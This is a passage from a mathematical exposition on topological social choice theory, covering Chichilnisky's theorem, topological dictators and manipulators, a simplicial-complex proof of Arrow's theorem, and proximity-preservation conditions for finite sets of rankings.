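- If society is at 0, it sides with everyone else. It never reaches 180 at any stage, so it makes no net turn, and agent k's degree is 0.

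Every agent's degree is therefore 0 or 1. The Pareto condition implies unanimity, so the degrees add up to 1 by the sum formula. This means that exactly one agent has degree 1. Lauwers gives the corresponding argument for spheres of every dimension.

### Vetoes and manipulators

Society adopts the preference of the agent with degree 1 whenever all the others share the exact opposite preference. If 99 members of a committee are at 0 degrees and this agent is at 180 degrees, the social preference is at 180 degrees.

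The no-veto condition rules out this outcome by requiring that a single agent never prevail when everyone else agrees on the opposite preference. No continuous rule for three or more agents satisfies both this condition and the Pareto condition. For the same reason, no continuous Pareto rule can always follow the majority when the agents split into two camps with exactly opposite preferences.

A manipulator is an agent who can obtain any social preference by choosing what to report, whatever the others report. The agent with degree 1 is a manipulator, because the social preference goes all the way round as that agent's preference does. The other agents have degree 0 and are not manipulators, because none of them can move the social preference to the opposite of p when everyone else reports p. A continuous Pareto rule therefore has exactly one manipulator, as Chichilnisky showed in her 1983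 survey.

Without the Pareto condition, a continuous and unanimous rule can have more than one manipulator, as when both agents are manipulators under the rule 2θ₁ − θ₂. If agent 1 wants society at 0 degrees and agent 2 wants it at 90, each can respond to the other's report with one that gets exactly what they want, so their reports never settle. Chichilnisky concluded that some games of this kind have a Nash equilibrium (a set of reports that no agent can gain by changing alone) only if one player can manipulate the result more than the others.

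### Deforming a rule into dictatorship

Every continuous Pareto rule has degree 1 for one agent and degree 0 for everyone else, just as a dictatorship does. With two agents, the rule also deforms continuously into that agent's dictatorship.

To see why, suppose agent 1 has degree 1. When the agents are exactly opposed, society sides with agent 1. Otherwise it is on the shorter arc between them, which doesn't contain the opposite of agent 1's preference. Society is therefore never exactly opposed to agent 1, and we can slide its preference to agent 1's with

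H(p₁, p₂, t) = (1 − t)F(p₁, p₂) + t p₁,

scaled to length one. The arrows F(p₁, p₂) and p₁ never cancel, so the deformation is continuous. We can call agent 1 the topological dictator. Baigent uses the term "homotopic dictator".

For more agents, Chichilnisky added the weak positive association condition. Suppose society's preference is the exact opposite of agent k's. If all the other agents then adopt society's preference, society must not switch to agent k's. This seems a mild requirement, since the others have only moved towards what society already preferred.

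If all the others are exactly opposed to the agent with degree 1, society sides with that agent. The condition then implies that society is never exactly opposed to that agent at any profile, so the formula for H works as before and the proof is complete. Lauwers reports that Koshevoy later proved the result for two goods without the extra condition.

Chichilnisky took this equivalence to be the topological basis of Arrow's theorem, and argued that Arrow's independence condition is not essential to the paradox. Baigent replies that her theorem is not of Arrow's type, because it doesn't show that desirable properties lead to an undesirable concentration of power. Arrow's conditions imply an actual dictator, whereas a rule that can be deformed into a dictatorship may itself be quite different from a dictatorship.

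### How much influence the other agent has

Under Lauwers's weighted rule for two agents, the weight shifts from agent 2 to agent 1 as their preferences move apart. Agent 1 is the topological dictator. With agent 1 at 0 degrees, the results are as follows:

| Agent 2 | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 1.83 | 9.1° |
| 60° | 1 | 1 | 30° |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.59 | 22.5° |
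| 120° | 1.73 | 0.27 | 8.3° |
| 170° | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.04° |

Agent 2 nearly decides the result when the two agents almost agree, but their reports then differ little. Whatever agent 2 reports, the social preference stays within 30 degrees of agent 1's report.

Agent 1 can also get its preferred outcome when the two agents' preferences are close, by misreporting. If agent 1 wants 0 degrees and agent 2 is at 10, an honest report makes the social preference 9.1 degrees. Reporting about 336 degrees instead makes it 0. This requires agent 1 to know what agent 2 will report.

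Oddly, the rule can also move society's choice away from one agent when the other agent moves closer to that agent. If agent 2 moves from 170 degrees to 60, closer to agent 1, society's choice moves from 0.04 degrees to 30, further from agent 1. As Chèze reports, MacIntyre proved in 1998 that, for two agents on the circle, every continuous Pareto rule that excludes this kind of response is an actual dictatorship. So a topological dictator here can fail to be an actual dictator only if the rule sometimes responds this way.

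### Is a topological dictator a dictator?

Saari (1997), in *Informational geometry of social choice*, argues that people misread Chichilnisky's theorem when they take it to produce another dictator. He prefers the term "dominant voter". Suppose a group is choosing a picnic spot on the beach around a lake. The dominant person picks a place, and someone else then moves it a little, perhaps out of the sun. Both people have helped determine the final spot, but gradually shrinking the second person's adjustments to nothing deforms the procedure into dictatorship.

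Saari represents a rule for two agents by drawing a curve for each result through all the profiles in the square that lead to it. Under a dictatorship, these curves are straight lines parallel to one side of the square. Under other Pareto rules the curves bend, but each must still cross the diagonal exactly once, at the profile where both agents have that result as their preference. Near the diagonal, the curves can turn almost at right angles to the dictator's lines, which gives the other agent most of the influence there.

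Lauwers's rule fits this description well. But Baigent constructs rules under which the topological dictator hardly dominates at all. With the agents' labels exchanged to match the example above, they work like this. Let g be the gap between the agents in degrees. Society is on the shorter arc between them, at a distance of

180(g/180)ᵗ degrees

from agent 2, where t is a fixed number of at least 1. If t = 1, the distance is g and agent 1 is a dictator. As t grows, society moves towards agent 2 at every gap less than 180. At exactly 180 it still sides with agent 1, who therefore remains the topological dictator.

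When t = 100, society's preference is within 0.6 degrees of agent 2's whenever the gap is 170 degrees or less. If the two agents' directions are independent and uniformly distributed on the circle, this happens with probability 17/18. By misreporting, agent 2 can also move society's preference anywhere except within about 10 degrees of the opposite of agent 1's. Under Lauwers's rule, by contrast, agent 2 could move it at most 30 degrees from agent 1's. Agent 2 has degree 0 in both cases, so an agent's degree is a poor measure of influence.

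Agent 1 does keep one special power under Baigent's rule. If agent 2 is at 0 degrees and agent 1 wants society at 90, agent 1 can get that result by reporting about 178.8. Baigent accepts that this is a kind of power, but argues that anyone worried about manipulation can study it directly, without using the concept of a homotopic dictator.

The rule is also too sensitive to small errors when the agents' preferences are almost exactly opposed. With agent 2 at 0 degrees, an error that places agent 1 at 179 degrees instead of 180 moves the social preference from 180 degrees to 103. Although the rule is continuous, it loses much of the protection against small errors that made continuity attractive. Baigent's example shows that a topological dictator need not be powerful in most cases, but a group would not want to use the rule.

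With three goods instead of two, linear preferences form an ordinary sphere, and Saari proves that under any continuous rule, at most one agent then has a nonzero degree. So no continuous rule there can give both agents degree 1, as θ₁ + θ₂ does on the circle. If a continuous rule on the sphere is also unanimous, exactly one agent has degree 1, even without the Pareto condition. Saari concludes that continuity severely limits the impact of almost all voters. But Baigent's formula also works on the sphere, along the shortest arc between the agents' preferences, and there too an agent with degree 0 can nearly always get the outcome they want.

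In *From decision problems to dethroned dictators*, Kronewetter and Saari (2008) trace topological dictators to holes in the domain, and argue that a group can remove them by using available information that its procedure ignores. Their example in *Applications of Topology to Decisions* is choosing where to locate a satellite, with a sphere as the set of possible positions. Unlike Saari's earlier objection, this remedy changes what the group asks its members, and so avoids the theorem instead of showing that its conclusion is harmless.

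### A Pareto rule that doesn't deform into dictatorship

A deformation can pass through rules that nobody would accept, so *On isotopic dictators and homological manipulators* (Baryshnikov, 2000) uses a stricter comparison. Two rules are Pareto-isotopic if one can be deformed into the other through rules that all satisfy the Pareto condition.

Under Chichilnisky's assumptions, including weak positive association, this makes no difference. The deformation H mixes society's preference with one agent's. If all agents strictly prefer a to b, then society's preference also ranks a strictly above b, and so does any such mixture. Every intermediate rule therefore meets the Pareto condition.

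Without weak positive association, a continuous Pareto rule need not be Pareto-isotopic to any dictatorship. Baryshnikov constructed an example with four agents and three goods. He presents it as the first existence result for a preference space with holes that needs no restriction on preferences.

The rule still has exactly one agent with degree 1, who is its only manipulator. But it must sometimes give society the exact opposite of that agent's honest preference, since otherwise H would deform it into dictatorship through Pareto rules. Suppose this happens and the other three agents then adopt society's preference. They now agree and exactly oppose the manipulator, so society switches from the preference they adopted to the manipulator's. Baryshnikov's rule is further from dictatorship than Lauwers's in a topological sense, but this reversal makes it hard to recommend as a way of sharing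 power.

### Why the notion is empty without holes

On a contractible space, every continuous rule deforms into every dictatorship. For example, if two agents' preferences are on the arc from 0 to 90 degrees, the formula

((1 + t)θ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂)/2

gives the average at t = 0 and agent 1's preference at t = 1. Letting t run from 0 to −1 instead leads to agent 2's preference. Every intermediate rule is a weighted average and meets the Pareto condition, so Baryshnikov's stricter comparison doesn't separate the rules either.

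We can deform the average into a dictatorship, but nobody would object to it for that reason, so being deformable into a dictatorship is not a defect in itself. On a sphere, the notion does single out one agent, because one agent's dictatorship doesn't deform into another's. But the objectionable consequences there are that this agent can override everyone else when they all share the opposite preference, and can obtain any result by misreporting, both of which we can state without deformations.

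### Twins and abstainers

Giving up anonymity doesn't avoid the two paradoxes that Chèze derived from the agents' degrees. Even a dictatorship violates his twin condition, which requires the social preference to move closer to one agent's preference when another agent adopts it. If agent 1 is a dictator and agent 2 adopts agent 3's preference, the social preference doesn't change.

However, the twin condition also excludes some reasonable rules on spaces without holes. Suppose three agents on the quarter circle are at 0, 40 and 90 degrees, and society takes the average, about 43 degrees. If the agent at 90 moves to 40, the average falls to about 27, which is further from 40 than before. So a violation of the twin condition does not by itself show that the preference space has a hole.

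The no-show paradox is more informative. It occurs when an agent's participation fails to bring society's preference closer to the agent's own, although the two didn't already match. Averaging avoids the paradox on the quarter circle, because adding a number to a list always moves the average towards that number. On a sphere the paradox is unavoidable, and Chèze's proof shows that it can already arise when a third agent joins two others.

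Voting over separate candidates has a no-show paradox too, in which a voter gets a better result by staying at home. Chèze recounts that Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and 25 voters, the paradox affects every single-winner voting rule that picks any candidate who beats all others in pairwise votes. In 2016, Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12 and found such a rule that avoids the paradox with up to 11.

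## Deriving Arrow's theorem from the shape of the set of rankings

The topological arguments so far concern preferences that vary continuously, whereas Arrow's rankings form a finite list with no obvious circle or sphere. In *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993), Yuliy Baryshnikov constructed such a shape by recording which comparisons between options can occur in the same ranking. Arrow's theorem then follows from a sum of degrees like the one used to prove Chichilnisky's theorem.

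### A band of six rankings

With three options, a, b and c, and no ties, there are six possible statements about a pair of options: a > b, b > a, b > c, c > b, c > a and a > c, where a > b means that a ranks above b. Each statement corresponds to a vertex. An edge joins two vertices if some ranking makes both statements true, and a filled triangle joins three vertices if some ranking makes all three true.

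Only opposite statements, such as a > b and b > a, can't hold together. Each vertex therefore has edges to four others, which makes 12 edges. A triangle needs one statement about each pair of options, so there are eight possible triangles. Six of them are rankings. For example, a > b, b > c and a > c make up the ranking abc. The other two are the cycles

a > b, b > c, c > a and b > a, c > b, a > c,

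which stay hollow because no ranking contains them.

The result is an octahedron with two opposite faces missing. The six remaining triangles, one for each ranking, form a band in the order abc, acb, cab, cba, bca, bac and back to abc. Neighbouring rankings differ by one swap of adjacent options. The band can shrink within itself to the circle around its middle, and in this sense it has the shape of a circle.

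### Nerves and spheres

Baryshnikov's figure is a nerve. To build a nerve, we cover a set with overlapping subsets and draw a vertex for each subset. We then fill in the edge, triangle or higher-dimensional piece between any vertices whose subsets all have a member in common. Here the set consists of the six rankings, and one subset consists of the three that put a above b. A figure built from such pieces is called a simplicial complex, or complex for short.

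A nerve often has the same shape as the space it comes from. Lauwers illustrates this with a circle covered by three arcs, each overlapping the next. The nerve is a hollow triangle, which is also a loop. If only two arcs cover the circle, they overlap in two separate places, and the nerve is a single edge, which has no hole. By the nerve theorem, the nerve has the same shape as the space if every overlap is either empty or contractible.

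This theorem gives the shape for any number k of options. We represent the options' scores as a point (x₁, …, xₖ) and leave out the points where all scores are equal. For each pair of options, the points with xᵢ > xⱼ form a convex region. These regions cover the space, and any overlap between them is also convex. A collection of regions overlaps exactly when some ranking places option i above option j for every region xᵢ > xⱼ in the collection. The complex of rankings is therefore the nerve of this cover, so it has the shape of the space of scores. Shifting the scores to add up to zero and scaling them to length one shrinks that space to a sphere of dimension k − 2.

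With three options this is a circle. With four it is an ordinary sphere, even though the complex itself has 24 five-dimensional pieces, one for each ranking. With two options it is two separate points, and majority voting works, as it does for a single good.

### Where independence enters

Profiles have their own complex, in which each vertex records how all the agents vote on one pair. With two agents, for example, one vertex stands for "agent 1 puts a above b, and agent 2 puts b above a". There are three pairs and four ways to vote on each, so the complex has 12 vertices. A profile fixes the votes on all three pairs, so each of the 36 profiles corresponds to one filled triangle.

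Under independence, the votes on a and b determine society's ranking of a and b. The rule therefore sends each vertex of the profile complex to a vertex of the ranking complex. The three vertices of a profile go to the three statements in its social ranking, so filled triangles go to filled triangles. Extending the map linearly across the edges and triangles makes it continuous.

Without independence, the same votes on a and b could give a > b at one profile and b > a at another, as they can under the Borda count, so the vertex would have no single image. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, also prove the converse: if a map sends triangles to triangles and each vertex to a statement about the same pair, it comes from a rule that satisfies independence.

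Universal domain also matters. Majority voting maps every vertex to a vertex, but it sends the boundary of the filled triangle for Condorcet's profile to a hollow triangle, so the map can't extend continuously across the filled one.

### From degrees to a dictator

For three options, n whole numbers describe each loop in the profile complex, up to deformation, by recording how many times each agent goes round the band. The profile complex doesn't in general have the shape of n circles multiplied together, for which this would be obvious. In terms of scores, such a product requires only that no agent be totally indifferent, while the profile complex also requires some pair of options on which no agent has a tie. Baryshnikov and Root (2023), in *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, show why this difference doesn't change the result: the extra points removed form sets of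 too low a dimension to affect the holes that matter here.

Let dⱼ be the number of times society goes round the band when agent j goes round once and the others don't. If all agents go round together, the Pareto condition makes society go round with them, so

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = 1.

To find dⱼ, take the loop through these three vertices:

- Agent j puts a above b, and the others vote on this pair in any way.
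- Everyone puts b above c.
- Agent j puts c above a, and everyone else puts a above c.

Any two of these vertices are compatible, so the loop's edges exist. All three together would make agent j's preferences cyclic, so the triangle is hollow and agent j's part of the loop goes once round the band. Every other agent has a consistent ranking, either abc or bac, so their part of the loop runs round a filled triangle and can be shrunk to a point.

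The rule sends the three vertices to three statements, one for each pair. If these form a ranking, society's loop also runs round a filled triangle, and dⱼ = 0. If they form either of the two cycles, society's loop goes once round the band in the same direction as agent j's, and dⱼ = 1. Every dⱼ is therefore 0 or 1, and since they add up to 1, exactly one agent has dⱼ = 1.

For this agent, society's statements must form a cycle. The Pareto condition makes one of them b > c, so the other two are c > a and a > b. Society therefore puts a above b whenever agent j does, however the others vote on that pair. The same argument works for every other pair, so agent j is a dictator.

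The sum also explains which of the eight candidate rules for three agents in D'Antoni's proof produce cycles. The rules differ only in which agents win when they stand alone, and dⱼ is 1 if agent j wins alone and 0 otherwise. The sum is 0 for majority voting, 2 for the three rules under which exactly two agents win alone, and 3 for the rule under which every agent does. Only the three dictatorships have a sum of 1, so the other five rules produce cycles.

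### Opening the circle

Lauwers reports Baryshnikov's observation that deleting two neighbouring rankings can make aggregation possible. If no agent has the ranking acb or cab, the other four triangles form a strip, which is contractible. These triangles represent the rankings in which b is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked when the options are ordered a, b, c. Majority voting therefore works for an odd number of agents.

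Not every pair of neighbours gives this result. The neighbours abc and acb share their first option instead of their last, and deleting them leaves four rankings in which a is never first. These four are not single-peaked, but reversing each ranking makes them single-peaked, so majority voting still works.

Deleting a single ranking is enough to open the circle. Suppose nobody has the ranking bac. The group can then use the following rule: it starts from cba and reverses the order of two options only if every agent prefers the reverse order. This could produce a cycle only if everyone preferred a to c, someone preferred b to a, and someone preferred c to b. But an agent who prefers b to a and a to c has the ranking bac, which is excluded. The rule is anonymous and meets the Pareto condition and independence, although any one agent can block a reversal. Majority voting can still produce a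 cycle, because all three rankings in Condorcet's profile are allowed.

These examples fit a conjecture, which Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol attribute to Baryshnikov and others, that a restricted set of profiles allows an acceptable rule exactly when its complex is contractible. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol disprove it with a polarised electorate. In their example, a and b are right-wing parties, c is a left-wing one, and nobody ranks c in the middle. This removes acb and bca, which lie on opposite sides of the band. The remaining triangles still meet at the vertices a > b and b > a, so the ranking complex keeps its hole, and the profile complex isn't contractible either.

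Two agents can still share power, with agent 1 deciding between a and b and agent 2 deciding whether c comes first or last. With an odd number of agents, pairwise majority voting also always produces a ranking, because each agent puts c either above both a and b or below both, so c wins both votes or loses both.

The impossibility proof fails because the restriction creates new holes in the profile complex. For two agents, counting the remaining vertices, edges and triangles shows that the complex has nine independent loops instead of two. The loop in which both agents go round together is no longer the sum of the loops in which each goes round alone.

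Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol also show that two restrictions can leave complexes of exactly the same shape even though only one allows a non-dictatorial rule. With two agents, a profile lists agent 1's ranking and then agent 2's. If we delete only (bac, acb) and (abc, bca), a non-dictatorial rule exists. Agent 1 decides between a and b, and c beats either one unless both agents rank c below it. This rule produces a cycle only at the two deleted profiles. If we instead delete only (bac, acb) and (bac, bca), every rule that meets the Pareto condition and independence is a dictatorship. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know which profiles the triangles represent.

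### What the two theorems share

| | Chichilnisky's theorem | Arrow's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | a sphere of linear preferences | a complex of rankings with the shape of a sphere |
| Why the rule gives a continuous map | continuity is an axiom | independence, together with a social ranking at every profile |
| Why the degrees add up to 1 | unanimity | the Pareto condition |
| What each agent's degree can be | the same whole number for all, by anonymity | 0 or 1 |
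| Conclusion | no rule exists | one agent is a dictator |

If we add anonymity to Arrow's conditions, all agents have the same degree d, and the equation 1 = nd excludes every rule. The two theorems are closest in this case. The same calculation on a sphere proves both. This is more exact than Lauwers's claim that Chichilnisky's paradox implies Arrow's theorem, because Arrow's conditions don't include anonymity, so Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't apply directly.

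The axioms also remain different, although independence implies a kind of stability. If one agent swaps two adjacent options, the only possible change in society's ranking is a swap of the same two options.

The conclusion is also stronger in Arrow's setting, where degree 1 makes an agent a dictator at every profile. Under Baigent's continuous rule, the agent with degree 1 hardly ever gets their way. The map in Arrow's setting can't depart gradually from dictatorship as Baigent's rule does, because each vertex has only two possible destinations.

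### A proof by counting

Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol replace degrees with a counting argument for two agents and three options. The argument uses the index lemma, which concerns a surface divided into triangles, with each vertex coloured 0, 1 or 2. We go round the surface's boundary anticlockwise, adding 1 for every edge that leads from colour 0 to colour 1 and subtracting 1 for every edge that leads from 1 to 0. The total equals the number of triangles with all three colours, counting a triangle as +1 when its colours run anticlockwise and −1 when they run clockwise.

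To apply the lemma to the profile complex, we number the three pairs of options 0, 1 and 2. We colour each vertex with its pair's number plus 1 if society chooses a > b, b > c or c > a there, and with its pair's number minus 1 if society chooses the opposite. We take colours modulo 3, so 3 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 2. Three vertices from different pairs then have three different colours exactly when society's choices form a cycle.

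No profile leads to a cycle, so no filled triangle has all three colours, and the boundary total must be zero. The boundary consists of four hollow triangles. In two of them the agents agree on every pair, and the Pareto condition makes these contribute 2 in all. In the other two the agents disagree on every pair, and these must therefore contribute −1 each. Society's choices also form a cycle in each of these two, so society sides with one agent on all three pairs. If it sided with different agents in the two triangles, some actual profile would produce a cycle, so the same agent wins every disagreement.

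This result follows from just 12 of the 36 profiles, those in which agent 2's ranking is one or two places ahead of agent 1's in the order round the band. These profiles form a cylinder. Along one edge the agents agree, so society must go once round the band with them. It must then also go round once along the other edge, where they disagree, and it can do so only by following agent 1 throughout or agent 2 throughout. The argument resembles the proof on the circle in which two agents turn together with a fixed gap between them.

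A short argument extends the theorem from three options to any larger number. Suppose agent k dictates the ranking of x, y and z, and prefers a to b, where a and b are two other options. Suppose the rankings then change so that agents who prefer a to b have a > y > x > b, and the rest have x > b > a > y. Everyone now prefers a to y and x to b, and agent k prefers y to x, so society must rank a > y > x > b. No agent's ranking of a and b has changed, so by independence society also preferred a to b before the change.

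Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol extend the theorem to more agents by adding them one at a time. No single step could cover every number of agents, because such a step would also cover infinite populations, for which Arrow's theorem is false.

The index lemma generalises Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangles that is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Tanaka had already linked Brouwer's theorem to Arrow's. Miku (2022), in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma*, proves directly that Arrow's theorem is equivalent to Sperner's lemma.

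### Beyond rankings

In the space of scores, the points where two options have equal scores form a plane (or a hyperplane, its counterpart in higher dimensions). These planes cut the space into regions, one for each ranking. In 2006, the mathematician Hiroaki Terao generalised Arrow's theorem by allowing other collections of planes through the origin. Each plane corresponds to a yes-or-no question, whether a point is on a given side of it, and each region corresponds to a consistent set of answers. A rule must determine society's answer to each question using only the agents' answers to that question, and if all agents are in the same region, the rule must place society there too.

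Terao proved that only dictatorships qualify if there are at least three planes and the collection doesn't split into independent parts. The second condition is needed because, when three planes are at right angles to each other, every combination of answers to the corresponding questions is consistent, so an odd number of agents can decide each question by majority vote.

*A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Okura, 2024) uses degrees only for the first half of the argument. If all agents but one stay in a fixed region, the sum formula shows that, for some choice of the remaining agent, society always adopts that agent's answers.

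The second half shows that this is still true when the others move. If they change their answers to one question, society's response to the agent can change only on that question. But society can't follow the agent on all but one question. With rankings, for example, if society followed an agent with the ranking acb on every pair except a and b, it would have b > a, a > c and c > b, which is a cycle. So society's response stays the same, and we can repeat the step until the others are in any regions we like.

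Baryshnikov and Root apply the method to rules that choose a single winner. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that if there are at least three options, each option wins at some profile, and no agent can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule always picks one particular agent's favourite. Together, the last two conditions are equivalent to unanimity and monotonicity. Unanimity means that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Monotonicity means that a winner keeps winning when rankings change, as long as no agent moves it below an option they had ranked it above.

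The complex of outcomes has one vertex for each statement of the form "a does not win". Any collection of these statements can hold together except the full set, since some option has to win. With three options the complex is a hollow triangle, and with k options it again has the shape of a sphere of dimension k − 2.

The profile complex is the same as before. To map it to the outcomes, Baryshnikov and Root show that the votes on a and b rule out one of the two. If we move a and b to the top of everyone's ranking without changing their order, either a or b must win. If c won instead, it would still win after we moved a to first place everywhere, even though everyone would then rank a first. Suppose a wins. Then b can't win at any other profile with the same votes on a and b, because by monotonicity b would still win after we moved a and b to the top. The vertex for these votes therefore maps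 to "b does not win". A degree calculation then shows that there is exactly one dictator. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but its conditions ensure that the votes on each pair are enough to define the map.

### Cycles and twisted surfaces

The two hollow triangles in the band represent the two possible cycles. In *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) examine what happens when we treat the cycles as objects in their own right. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a cycle is acceptable. Filling in both triangles then completes the octahedron, which has the shape of a sphere.

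If preferences must be transitive, a cycle is a contradiction, because a > b and b > c imply a > c, but the cycle also contains c > a. By the same reasoning, each cycle implies all six statements, so the two cycles are logically equivalent. Livson and colleagues therefore glue the two edges of the band together, matching the cycles by the order in which they list the options, a > b > c > a with a > c > b > a. These run round the band in opposite directions, so the gluing needs a twist. The result is a Klein bottle, a closed surface that is non-orientable, meaning it has no consistent inside and outside.

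Whether the gluing needs a twist depends on how we match the cycles. Matching each statement with its opposite, a > b with b > a and so on, needs no twist and gives an ordinary torus, which is orientable. Livson and colleagues argue that gluing without a twist would identify preferences that are neither the same nor opposite, but this matching seems to avoid that problem.

Livson and colleagues also restate Arrow's theorem in these terms. The model of a rule for three options is the plain band if the rule never produces a cycle, and is non-orientable if it does. Arrow's theorem then becomes the statement that every non-dictatorial rule that meets the Pareto condition and independence has a non-orientable model. They call this a reformulation rather than an independent proof because it relies on D'Antoni's result that such a rule must produce a cycle.

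## Finite sets of options: what can stand in for continuity

In Baryshnikov's proof of Arrow's theorem, the independence condition turns a rule for rankings into a continuous map. Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't assume independence, so to apply it to a finite set of rankings we would have to rely on continuity alone, which every rule on a finite set satisfies.

### Why continuity has no effect

We can measure the distance between two rankings without ties by counting the pairs of options that they order differently. The rankings abc and acb are 1 apart because they differ only on b and c, while abc and cba are 3 apart. Two different rankings are always at least 1 apart.

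We can therefore take δ = 1/2 in the definition of continuity. If every agent's ranking moves by less than 1/2, no ranking has changed, so the result hasn't either. The same argument works for any other distance on a finite set. The topology on such a set is discrete, which means no two different members are close to each other. Chèze describes classical social choice theory as the study of aggregation rules under this topology.

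Chichilnisky rules are then easy to find. Suppose two agents rank three options without ties, so there are six possible rankings and 36 profiles. Unanimity determines the result at the six profiles where the agents agree. The other 30 profiles form 15 pairs, and the two profiles in each pair differ only in which agent has which ranking. Anonymity requires the same result at both, but that result can be any of the six rankings, so there are 6¹⁵ rules, or about 470 billion. This is consistent with the existence theorem, because a finite set consists of separate points, and a single point is contractible.

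Some of these rules are sensible, such as the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the agents' rankings and breaks ties by a fixed order. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) notes that essentially every commonly considered rule for combining rankings is anonymous and unanimous.

But most of the 470 billion rules are useless. One of them gives abc when both agents have the preference abc, but cba when one agent switches to acb. Continuity was meant to exclude jumps like this, so a finite version of the theorem needs another condition that excludes them.

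### Requiring closer profiles to give closer results

In 1987, Baigent proposed a condition called proximity preservation, which compares the sizes of changes. Let p, q and r be profiles, and let d be a distance between rankings. If

d(p₁, q₁) + … + d(pₙ, qₙ) < d(p₁, r₁) + … + d(pₙ, rₙ),

then the rule F must satisfy

d(F(p), F(q)) ≤ d(F(p), F(r)).

Proximity preservation requires that if q is closer to p than r is, the result at q is no further from the result at p than the result at r is. *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?* (Huang 2004) uses this version. Lauwers gives a stronger one, with a strict inequality in the conclusion.

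Baigent proved that no anonymous and unanimous rule preserves proximity, whichever distance we choose. In *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*, Eckert and Lane (2002) give a short proof. Suppose agent 1 has abc and agent 2 has bac, which are 1 apart, and compare two changes:

- Agent 1 adopts agent 2's ranking. The total change is 1.
- The agents swap rankings. The total change is 2.

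By anonymity, the swap doesn't alter the result. Adopting agent 2's ranking is a smaller change than the swap, so it can't alter the result either. The same reasoning applies to any two rankings and any number of agents, so the result never changes when one agent adopts another's ranking.

If the agents in any profile adopt agent 1's ranking one at a time, the result stays the same, so it depends only on agent 1's ranking. By anonymity, it also depends only on agent 2's ranking. Since these two rankings can vary independently, the result is the same at every profile. An anonymous rule that preserves proximity is therefore constant, which is a stronger conclusion than that it violates unanimity.

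Eckert and Lane object that adding up distances assumes the sizes of changes in different agents' rankings can be compared. To compare changes, their own proof needs only the condition that a change counts as larger if at least one agent moves further and no agent moves less far. The swap counts as larger under this condition because agent 1 moves as far as before and agent 2 moves as well. Their proof also works for any number of agents, whereas Huang finds a gap in Baigent's original proof when the number is odd.

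*Preservation of Proximity and Merging Functions* obtains a similar impossibility for elections in which each agent names a single candidate.

### Is the condition too strong?

Baigent's condition excludes even dictatorship. Suppose three agents all rank the options abc and agent 1 is the dictator. If agent 1 switches to acb, the total change is 1 and society's ranking changes. If agents 2 and 3 switch instead, the total change is 2 but society's ranking stays the same. The smaller change has the larger effect, which the condition forbids. Huang proves that with three or more agents, no unanimous rule preserves proximity. With two agents, only dictatorships can, and only if all preferences are equally far apart.

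Huang argues that the condition is a poor substitute for continuity. It was supposed to prevent small changes in preferences from having large effects, but it also prevents large changes from having small effects, which continuity allows.

Averaging angles on the quarter circle shows the difference. If both agents are at 45 degrees, so is society. If one moves to 0 degrees and the other to 90, the moves cancel out and the average stays at 45. Baigent's condition then requires society to stay at 45 degrees after any smaller change from the starting position. But if only one agent moves, from 45 to 46 degrees, the average becomes 45.5, so averaging violates the condition even though it is continuous.

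In continuous spaces, the condition allows very few rules. Huang shows that, in a convex set, a rule that preserves proximity and can produce every result must multiply all distances by the same number. A profile of n preferences has n times as many dimensions as a single preference, and a map that scales all distances equally cannot reduce the number of dimensions unless it sends everything to one point.

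In *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, Eckert (2004) reformulates the condition to fit better with anonymity. The new condition still leads to an impossibility if we also require, roughly, that agents can sometimes compensate for each other's decisive changes, as the two agents do when they move to 0 and 90 degrees.

Huang suggests comparing the changes agent by agent. If every agent's ranking moves less far from p to q than from p to r, then the result must move no farther from p to q than from p to r. Dictatorship satisfies this condition, which Huang calls "much weaker but clearly rational".

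It still excludes any rule that is both anonymous and unanimous for two agents with three options. Suppose agent 1 has abc and agent 2 has cba. If they swap, each moves a distance of 3, and by anonymity the result stays the same. If they both switch to acb instead, they move distances of 1 and 2. Both distances are less than 3, so the result must again stay the same. By unanimity the new result is acb, so the original result was acb. But if they both switch to bac, they also move distances of 1 and 2, so by the same reasoning the original result was bac, which is a contradiction.

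Lauwers reports that Baigent and Nitzan both obtained positive results in 1989 by relaxing proximity preservation. Nitzan's article, *More on the Preservation of Preference Proximity and Anonymous Social Choice*, concerns "metric respect for unanimity". The Kemeny rule, for example, uses distance in a less demanding way. It finds the unanimous profile closest to the actual profile and chooses the ranking that the agents share there. It doesn't require distances between other profiles to match distances between results.

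Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, require that when a profile moves closer to one agent's view, the social choice doesn't move further from that view. This resembles Chèze's twin condition. They prove that dictatorships are the only functions satisfying the proximity condition among those that merge the agents' inputs and don't depend on the choice of zero and unit.

### Sites round a lake

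A different approach limits only the effects of small changes. Baryshnikov (1997), in *Topological and discrete social choice*, considers n people choosing a picnic spot on the beach round a lake, as in Saari's example, but with only k possible sites. Each person names a favourite site. The rule must be anonymous, unanimous and stable, which means that if one person changes their favourite to a neighbouring site, the group's choice moves by at most one site. As Lauwers states the result, no such rule exists if k > 2n.

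We can prove this by counting turns, as on the continuous circle. Suppose agent 1 moves one site along, then agent 2 does, then agent 1 moves back, and then agent 2 moves back. The group's choice ends where it began after at most four steps. If the lake has five or more sites, four steps aren't enough to go round it, so the choice makes no net turn. The order in which agents move therefore doesn't affect the number of turns, and the sum formula holds. If each agent going round alone takes the group's choice round d times, all n going round together take it round nd times.

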